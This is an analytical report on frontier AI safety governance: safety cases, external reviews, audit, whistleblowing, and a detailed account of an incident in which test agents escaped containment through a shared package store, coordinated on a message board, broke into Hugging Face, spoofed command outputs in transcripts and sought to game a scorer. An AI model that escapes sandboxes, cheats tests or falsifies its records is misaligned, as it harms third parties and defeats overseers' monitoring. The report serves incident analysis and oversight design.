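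### Can such arguments be trusted?

A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to argue for release, and it can also change the claim that its argument must support. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, the company wrote that its models might give such actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might well have led to the opposite conclusion under the old wording. Anthropic says the new version better tracks the threat it is worried about. This may be right, since "significantly help" is broad enough to describe a good textbook. The August report has a section on the change, so readers can at least see that it happened.

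The usual remedy is to give the evidence to someone who is free to disagree in public. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review and a review by METR. Both sets of reviewers saw the passages redacted from the public version, and Anthropic (2025) asked them whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR (2026) reviewed the text as it first received it, then produced a second review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommends the original review to readers. Publishing both prevents a company from quietly fixing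 an argument after a critic has found a flaw.

METR criticised the argument, whose conclusion could still be true. When it assessed the models covered by the August report, with much fuller access, it agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low. Reviewers with less access can test the reasoning better than the facts. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal text. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, though it asked for no redactions.

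Some evidence suggests that internal assessments can reach unwelcome conclusions. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision was easier than it would have been for a model that customers would have loved, because a model that misreports its work is also a bad product.

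Another objection is that nobody can put a number on the confidence such documents express. If a conclusion needs eight independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is only 0.95^8, or about 66%. Anthropic's eight claims do not combine so simply, because some describe a second line of defence in case others fail. Its verbal ratings also make agreement hard to interpret, because two assessors can both call a risk "low" when one means one in a hundred and the other means one in ten thousand.

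Writing out the assumptions helps more than inventing precise figures would, because a reader who doubts an assumption can see which conclusions depend on it. For example, someone who thinks Anthropic's models often recognise when they are being tested can discount the alignment assessment and still give some weight to the claims about controls.

Unknown failures are harder to deal with because an author cannot write down an assumption that never occurred to them. Anthropic makes this problem visible by claiming that its threat modelling is sufficient, but the claim cannot solve it. A condition for withdrawing the case can sometimes catch an unforeseen failure if the condition tests whether the case is complete. In the bioweapon example, the company could commit to withdrawing its claim whenever the servers' traffic count includes requests missing from the classifier's log. Anthropic could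 have found its contractor gap with that comparison in May 2025, even if nobody had thought about contractors. The comparison would not reveal stolen weights, because a thief's copy sends no traffic through the company's servers.

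## Investigations after incidents

When a safety control fails in use, the failure shows what the control did when the company needed it. A test can show this only for conditions that someone thought of beforehand. A failure can also be more informative than a success. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 90% chance that a containment system is sound, meaning that 1% of serious escape attempts succeed, and a 10% chance that it is poor, so that half of them succeed. If the system withstands one attempt, the auditor's confidence that it is sound rises only to about 95%, because a poor system would also have withstood it half the time. If the attempt succeeds, the auditor's confidence falls to about 15%:

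(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15

The auditor also needs to know how many serious attempts there were. One success in 300 attempts would be strong evidence that the system is sound, since a poor system would have let about 150 through. Investigators therefore need records of failed attempts too.

### What an incident file should hold

An incident file collects the evidence about one failure, so that someone who was not there can check the company's explanation.

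| Entry | Contents | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Events and times, from the first sign to the last repair | System timestamps, the victim's logs |
| Control expected to act | The measure that should have prevented the harm, and its settings that day | Design documents, change records |
| Control that acted | Whatever revealed or stopped the failure, including a tip from outside | Alerts, emails |
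| Who knew when | Each team that saw a sign, and what it decided | Case notes, on-call records |
| Remedy | What the company changed, and who approved it | The running system |
| Proof that the remedy works | A test that the old system would have failed | The same test, run by someone else |

The entry on who knew about the incident, and when, is usually the hardest to get, because it can embarrass people and expose the company to lawsuits. It can also affect when the company must report the incident, since some laws start a reporting deadline when a company discovers a serious incident.

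When an AI agent causes an incident, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive people, according to The Decoder. METR also wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address that cause. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

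### The attack on Hugging Face

The hosting company Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion. The company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing credentials, but it did not know which model was behind the attack.

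Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and, as METR understood the setup, no contact with each other. But they could install software from a shared internal package store, and they used the store to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

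OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack on Hugging Face. Its alert came on 19 July, six days after the activity there had ended, and concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies could identify the attacker only by comparing their records.

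OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, while OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July. The discrepancy is harmless here, but a one-day difference can matter when a company has to show how soon it acted.

### The warnings before the attack

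OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

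The agents' activity then crashed the package store on 4 July. Responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

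The alert on 27 June worked, but staff then made the wrong decision, which more monitors would not have fixed. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop an evaluation, which addresses that failure. An auditor would still want the case notes from that day, because OpenAI reports the decision but not the reasons for it. The on-call staff may have lacked a rule, the authority to stop the run, or an understanding of what the agents could do next, and each problem would need a different remedy.

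The July repair was a remedy without proof that it worked. OpenAI brought a rebuilt package store online at 01:16 on 6 July, after removing the shared credentials from new jobs and blocking the known flaw. Its timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses that day. Early on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the repair, an agent reached the internet. The three earlier attempts don't seem to have been meant as a test, and they would have been too few for a good one. By the formula for clean trials, three clean results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

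### Three accounts of the same attack

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main material | Its own logs and about 17,600 recovered agent actions | Internal system logs and agents' transcripts | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts |
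| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 29 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Attackers | One autonomous agent system | Agents running two OpenAI models | About 700 agents |
| Motive | Stealing the test's solutions | Finding the solutions | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |
| Altered transcripts | No access to the transcripts | None seen to affect the logs its monitors read | About 7%, in places |

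Hugging Face was best placed to establish what the attackers had reached. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, draws on logs recovered from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face matched these logs with records from its own platform and concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a related test. But it had what SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes as the victim's view. It referred to "the agent", whereas METR, which had the message board, counted about 700 agents.

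The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI also says they were looking for answers to cheat with. METR thinks most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had already concluded their tasks were impossible, and they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how to get a pass anyway. METR has better evidence on this than Hugging Face because METR read the agents' written reasoning. All three accounts, though, describe agents trying to cheat on a test. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

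Impossible tasks probably contributed to the attack. OpenAI found 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as tasks that some model had solved. METR cites a higher estimate from ExploitGym's developers, who think that around 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If both figures are right, models may have passed some impossible tasks by other means. The agents went to great lengths to fool a check on how they got their answers, but according to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

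OpenAI had the widest view of events, but most of its account of its own conduct is supported only by its own statements. It set the dates for METR's review and agreed the questions with METR. The review did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded, so METR did not examine the decision of 27 June. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike and says it did so to validate its understanding of the incident. CrowdStrike's role was partly to assist OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement that can keep an expert's work confidential.

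### How the reviewers read the logs

METR's first set of about 285 transcripts was a poor basis for general conclusions. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that used the message board without joining the attack were likely to be missing. After METR noted this kind of gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple search for use of the board. Some were already in the first set. METR then took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity, because many were incomplete.

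Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, running roughly 5% of the agents. One reviewing agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of deliberate deception by its reviewing agents but says it cannot rule it out.

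METR states these limits openly, and they affect some findings more than others. A count of messages is fairly easy to check, but a judgement about why hundreds of agents joined an attack depends much more on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected for the researchers. A second review using another company's model would help, because that model would be less likely to miss the same things.

AI models' safeguards can hinder these investigations. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters. An auditor who expects to read agents' logs should arrange access to a suitable model before an incident.

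### Altered evidence

The most important disagreement is about the transcripts. METR found at least 96 in which an agent made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agents' written reasoning suggested that the output was meant for the automated scorer, and OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

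But OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR says the false outputs appeared in the transcripts it received, which OpenAI had attested were unredacted. OpenAI and METR may mean different logs. If they mean the same ones, OpenAI's statement is wrong, and its monitors could miss what an agent actually did. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not settle the point there.

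The message board raises a similar problem. OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, and it thinks later changes are unlikely, but it had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest. A company can reduce this doubt by continuously copying its logs to a system that the agents cannot reach.

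### Evidence that the remedies work

OpenAI's immediate measures included stopping ExploitGym and removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of internal models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they shut down another version that they had found still running. Searching the servers for running models provides better evidence of a shutdown than a report that it is complete.

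For the longer term, OpenAI is isolating research systems more strictly, expanding its monitoring and building a tool to stop evaluations across the company. It also tested the protections that customers get. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold, and an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are encouraging for customers but are weaker evidence about research, where OpenAI deliberately leaves out some of those protections.

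The September incident, in which a model in training reached the live internet, was a better test of the remedies. Containment failed again, through a different weakness, but OpenAI's monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes. In July, more than 11 days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. September is only one case, but it suggests that detection had improved more than containment.

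### California's complaint

Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the federal law against computer hacking. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead brought a civil case under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, dated 16 November 2026, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has tested the state's allegations.

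In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to prevent a breakout. The attorney general calls these statements misleading and says that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies. A company could therefore have to use its operating records to prove in court that a safety statement on its website is true.

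The attorney general also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this, and the company has conceded that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI, in its August report, attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Agents had already reached the internet through the same package store in May, so another escape by that route was foreseeable by July, although OpenAI could hardly have predicted the particular software flaws, some of which were previously unknown.

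The state's complaint is less fair in describing OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and its responders made the contact that established the link. But Hugging Face had announced the breach three days before that alert.

According to the attorney general, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control and how many runs there were. An agent leaving a note for another agent is much less serious than an agent breaking into a company, and the July message board could count as one incident or as 1,200. Eighty incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand over 80,000 runs, but one in a million over 80 million.

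The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, an official with legal powers got less than METR, which received over a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks. OpenAI had reasons to treat them differently, since METR had agreed to let it redact non-public information and could not sue it for penalties. Voluntary access therefore doesn't reliably show what a company will hand over in a dispute.

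### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's disclosures in July and August 2026 were smaller in scale and included more numbers. It found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one per 47,000. Knowing the total number of runs makes this count easier to interpret than OpenAI's 80.

Anthropic also raised its risk ratings after the break-ins and the gap in its contractors' classifiers. OpenAI's incident report lists more technical repairs but has no revised risk rating. An incident file should include a revised rating, because other conclusions in the company's safety argument may have relied on the failed control.

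### Failures that nobody noticed

Incidents are a biased sample of failures, because a failure becomes an incident only when somebody notices it. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore report more incidents while becoming safer. Searching old records can reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the attack. It also found that an agent had first written a file to the package store on 20 April, more than a month before the earliest staff sighting it reports.

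Two independent searches of the same records can give a rough estimate of what both missed. If one team finds *a* failures, another finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the total is about

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the first team finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all failures, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are still missing.

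The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same things, as they might if both use GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs. It also leaves out any failure that an agent removed from the transcripts before either team began.

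## Duties of the company and duties of individual staff

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test did not need to be stopped, and the agents in that test went on to attack Hugging Face. California has since sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Employees made the judgement, but the company has to answer for it in court. To find out why a control failed, an auditor needs to know which duties belonged to the company and which to particular people.

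### What the company owes and what its staff owe

A company is a legal person, so it can sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A frontier developer must obey the law, keep its contracts and avoid misleading the public about its safeguards. It can do this only through people, so it must assign each duty to someone with the time and authority to carry it out.

Staff owe most of their duties to the company, under their employment contracts and its internal policies. Four of these duties produce much of the evidence that auditors use.

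| Duty of the employee | What the company has to provide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules for handling sensitive information | Clear written rules, and no more access than the job requires | Access logs, written permissions |
| Record decisions | Time to write them down, and a place to do it | Case notes, approvals |
| Report departures from policy | A channel that people trust | Register of departures |
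| Sign only true statements | Access to the facts, and freedom to refuse | The signed statement |

It is hard to blame an employee for neglecting a duty if the company has not met its own duties. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff in June may have had no rule about when to stop a test.

People can also honestly sign something false. Anthropic rated its risk as very low in February 2026 without considering the platforms where its classifiers were off. A signed statement is more useful if it specifies what the signer checked. An auditor can test "I compared the classifier's log with the servers' traffic count for March and found no missing requests", but can do little with "our classifiers are working". Sometimes the company has to vouch for what its employees say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which the evaluator Apollo Research cannot publish what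 it learns only from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it.

### The three-lines model

Large companies often divide responsibility for controls among three groups, which auditors call the three lines. The teams that build and operate a product also run its controls. Risk and compliance staff set the rules for those controls, watch the results and challenge the teams. Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board.

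For a classifier against biological weapons, the engineers would keep the program running and fix faults. A risk team would set the highest acceptable miss rate and review the figures every week. Internal auditors would sample traffic from the servers and check whether the classifier had read it. They would also check whether the risk team had followed up when the figures got worse.

The auditors should not have designed the classifier or set the miss rate, because they would then be judging their own work. This separation is harder to achieve at an AI company than at a bank, because few people understand a new safeguard well and most of them probably helped build it.

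Checks by the engineers, the risk team and the auditors may not be independent. If the risk team and the auditors both rely on the engineers' log, a fault that stops the logging will mislead all three groups. Each group may also be less careful because it expects another to catch its mistakes.

### Four choices in setting up internal audit

Gomez and colleagues examine how a frontier developer could set up internal audit, which is already standard at listed companies and banks. In December 2025 they found little evidence that checks on AI developers went beyond particular technical claims to cover how the whole company is run. They divide the task into four choices: what to audit, who audits it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

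They compare three possible scopes for an audit: models, the systems around them, and governance. Model audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but they cost the most, need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Audits of systems such as logging and access control can use methods from ordinary IT auditing. Governance audits are the cheapest because they are mostly interviews and reading documents. Covering all three costs the most overall but makes auditors more likely to notice when a well-run committee is overseeing a control that doesn't work.

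Choosing between in-house and outside auditors involves a trade-off between security and credibility. In-house auditors know the company and can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may not trust their findings. A developer could recruit them from its safety teams, but they would then need a waiting period before auditing controls they had helped to design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but hiring one takes sensitive information out of the company, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells consultancy to the same client. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal chief audit executive, who is responsible for the audit plan and brings in outside specialists where needed. The most secret material can then stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief alone.

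A company can change this arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A weakness of mixed teams is that specialists who see only validated answers or checklists have to trust that the answers are true.

Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, and the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every six months. A year-old audit finding may therefore predate three major releases and a fourfold increase in training compute. The classifier gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms lasted about eleven months, so even well-run annual audits could have missed it if one took place just before the gap began and the next just after it ended. Quarterly tests of the same platforms would have fallen within the gap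 at least three times.

Auditing everything each quarter would take a lot of time from the people who run the controls. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. For sudden problems, they suggest quick reviews that take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. Automated auditing can run all the time without interrupting anyone, but the software is expensive to build and must itself be audited.

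An auditor may need access to four types of information: documents about how the company is organised, descriptions of its procedures, evidence of daily practice such as interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and model weights. The first two describe how a control is supposed to work. Testing whether it works requires evidence of daily practice or technical material. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of actual work found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

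By professional standards, internal auditors should have access to everything they need. Gomez and colleagues accept that this is dangerous when the material includes model weights, and suggest time limits, monitored sessions and sealed rooms. If the company still withholds technical evidence, the auditors should say they can give only limited assurance. The paper's conclusions come from other industries and published work, not from a trial at an AI developer, so its ratings of cost and friction are informed judgements. The time limits and sealed rooms may work less well in a company that changes its systems every week.

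### Who recommends, decides and can overrule

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive takes part in the main safety decisions. The OpenAI column below follows the April 2025 version of the company's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses and recommends | Internal specialists, with comments from colleagues and usually outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, an internal body |
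| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone the chief executive names |
| Oversees | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Can block or reverse | Board and Trust, whose approval is required if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Board |

The Responsible Scaling Officer does not fit neatly into the three-lines model. The officer helps make management decisions about risk but, under an earlier version of the policy, also received staff reports of breaches, which is a task for a compliance team. An officer who approved a release may not be the best person to receive a report that the approval was a mistake, so that version required a way for complaints about the officer to reach the board.

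Anthropic's plans from 2024 include a clearer example of a risk function, an Executive Risk Council that would oversee the company's security programmes and periodically check whether they met its legal, contractual and internal obligations. But executive leadership would sponsor the council, so it would not have the independence of internal audit. The closest thing to independent audit in Anthropic's current policy is probably the yearly outside check on its procedures.

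The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more influence over who reviews a risk report than over its conclusion, because it normally sees the report only after the decision. The Trust can also elect board members, which gives it slower, less direct influence over what the company does.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a normal risk function because it recommends safeguards and leaves the decision to others. The 2025 framework also lets the company's leaders decide without the group, so that the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. This power is sensible in an emergency, but leaders could also use it when they are in a hurry to release a model. OpenAI's more recent wording, that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, is no stricter. An auditor would want a list of every decision leaders made without the group's advice, with the reasons.

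A board's power to reverse a decision is useful only if the board hears about the decision in time, and a model in internal use can do harm before the board next meets. Internal audit would give the directors information that does not go through the managers they oversee.

The European Union's Code of Practice asks companies to write such roles down. Its eighth commitment covers responsibility for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must define who is responsible at each level of the company for overseeing these risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board or an equivalent body that it is adequate. These responsibilities closely match those of a board and the three lines, although, as Gomez and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't require a company to have its own audit department.

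A company could satisfy much of this commitment on paper with an organisation chart. An auditor could test the commitment by choosing a recent decision and asking the person responsible for it on the chart what they knew, what they could have stopped, and whether they had enough staff to do the job.

### Where liability falls

AI laws mostly penalise companies. California can seek civil penalties from large frontier developers under SB 53, its law on frontier AI, and the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Neither law sets a separate penalty for an executive whose company breaks these rules.

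There are good reasons to hold the company liable rather than individual employees. A company can pay more, and serious failures usually have several causes. For example, it would be unfair to blame the Hugging Face attack entirely on whoever was on call. But a fine costs the shareholders money and may cost the executive who took the risk very little.

Executives can still be personally liable under other laws. Under the US Securities Act, investors can sue a company's directors and the officers who sign its registration statement if it contains a material misstatement. Anthropic's leaders therefore had a personal reason to get the filing's statement about the research threshold right. Directors and officers can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation, so they also have a reason to record what they checked. Signing an ordinary voluntary risk report carries no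 comparable personal risk, unless the statement in it is fraudulent or breaks some other law.

### Protected reporting

An employee may learn of a safety failure long before an auditor does, but may lose a great deal by reporting it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

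Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that June. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. Those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share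 reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

These rules protect reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside safety organisations. An engineer outside the safety teams may not count as a covered employee, even though many failures start as ordinary software faults. An employee who reports anonymously can also be easy to identify if only three people knew the facts in the report.

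Retaliation is also difficult to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. SB 53 makes such a case easier to bring for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

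A bill in the US Congress would go further. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would protect independent contractors, as well as current and former employees, who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. Covering contractors matters because they may notice failures that regular staff never see, as Anthropic's problems with its contractor platforms suggest.

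Companies can also protect staff who report problems. Anthropic's written policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy forbids retaliation. A company policy can cover smaller breaches than a statute does, but the company itself decides whether it has retaliated.

Even when staff can report a concern safely, their report may change nothing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats led by Representative Casar. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees did their duty, and the company failed in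 how it handled their warning. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

Fear of dismissal can quickly make staff less likely to report failures. Suppose five people know about a failure and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If a colleague's dismissal lowers each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. This can happen even if the company had a good reason for the dismissal, because the remaining staff respond to what they believe happened.

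### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three people who had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

All three had argued publicly for more caution. Korbak and Balesni were also leading advocates of keeping a model's chain of thought readable, so that people can monitor it. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak worked with METR on its investigation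 of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later the company fired all three. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, which also includes much of what each side says about the reasons for the firings.

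| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and safety concerns played no part | They believe their safety work was the reason |
| Confidential information | An investigation confirmed that they had mishandled it | They never shared it with anyone outside the company |
| Explanation given to them | It found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes | They got no written explanation of what they had mishandled |
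| Signal | It was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening it |

The researchers say talking to outsiders was part of their work. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators, and he says managers told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers' letter also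 says he took care to remove sensitive details.

In its fullest reply, a statement of 9 October quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It did not identify the information or the rule involved. thezvi acknowledges that the company may have legal or ethical reasons for withholding these details, but considers it reasonable to doubt OpenAI given its record. He mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who says that OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. In that case, however, Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI told him exactly which action it had fired him for.

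The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee leaked a secret, and that 95% of leakers would use disappearing messages. If 80% of innocent colleagues use them too, finding them raises the chance only to about 12%. If only 10% of innocent colleagues do, it rises to about 51%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how common disappearing messages are among the company's staff, which OpenAI could have checked. An employee who uses them to discuss work also loses the record that could clear them. Written permission for each contact, and a channel that keeps the messages, would protect both the company and the employee.

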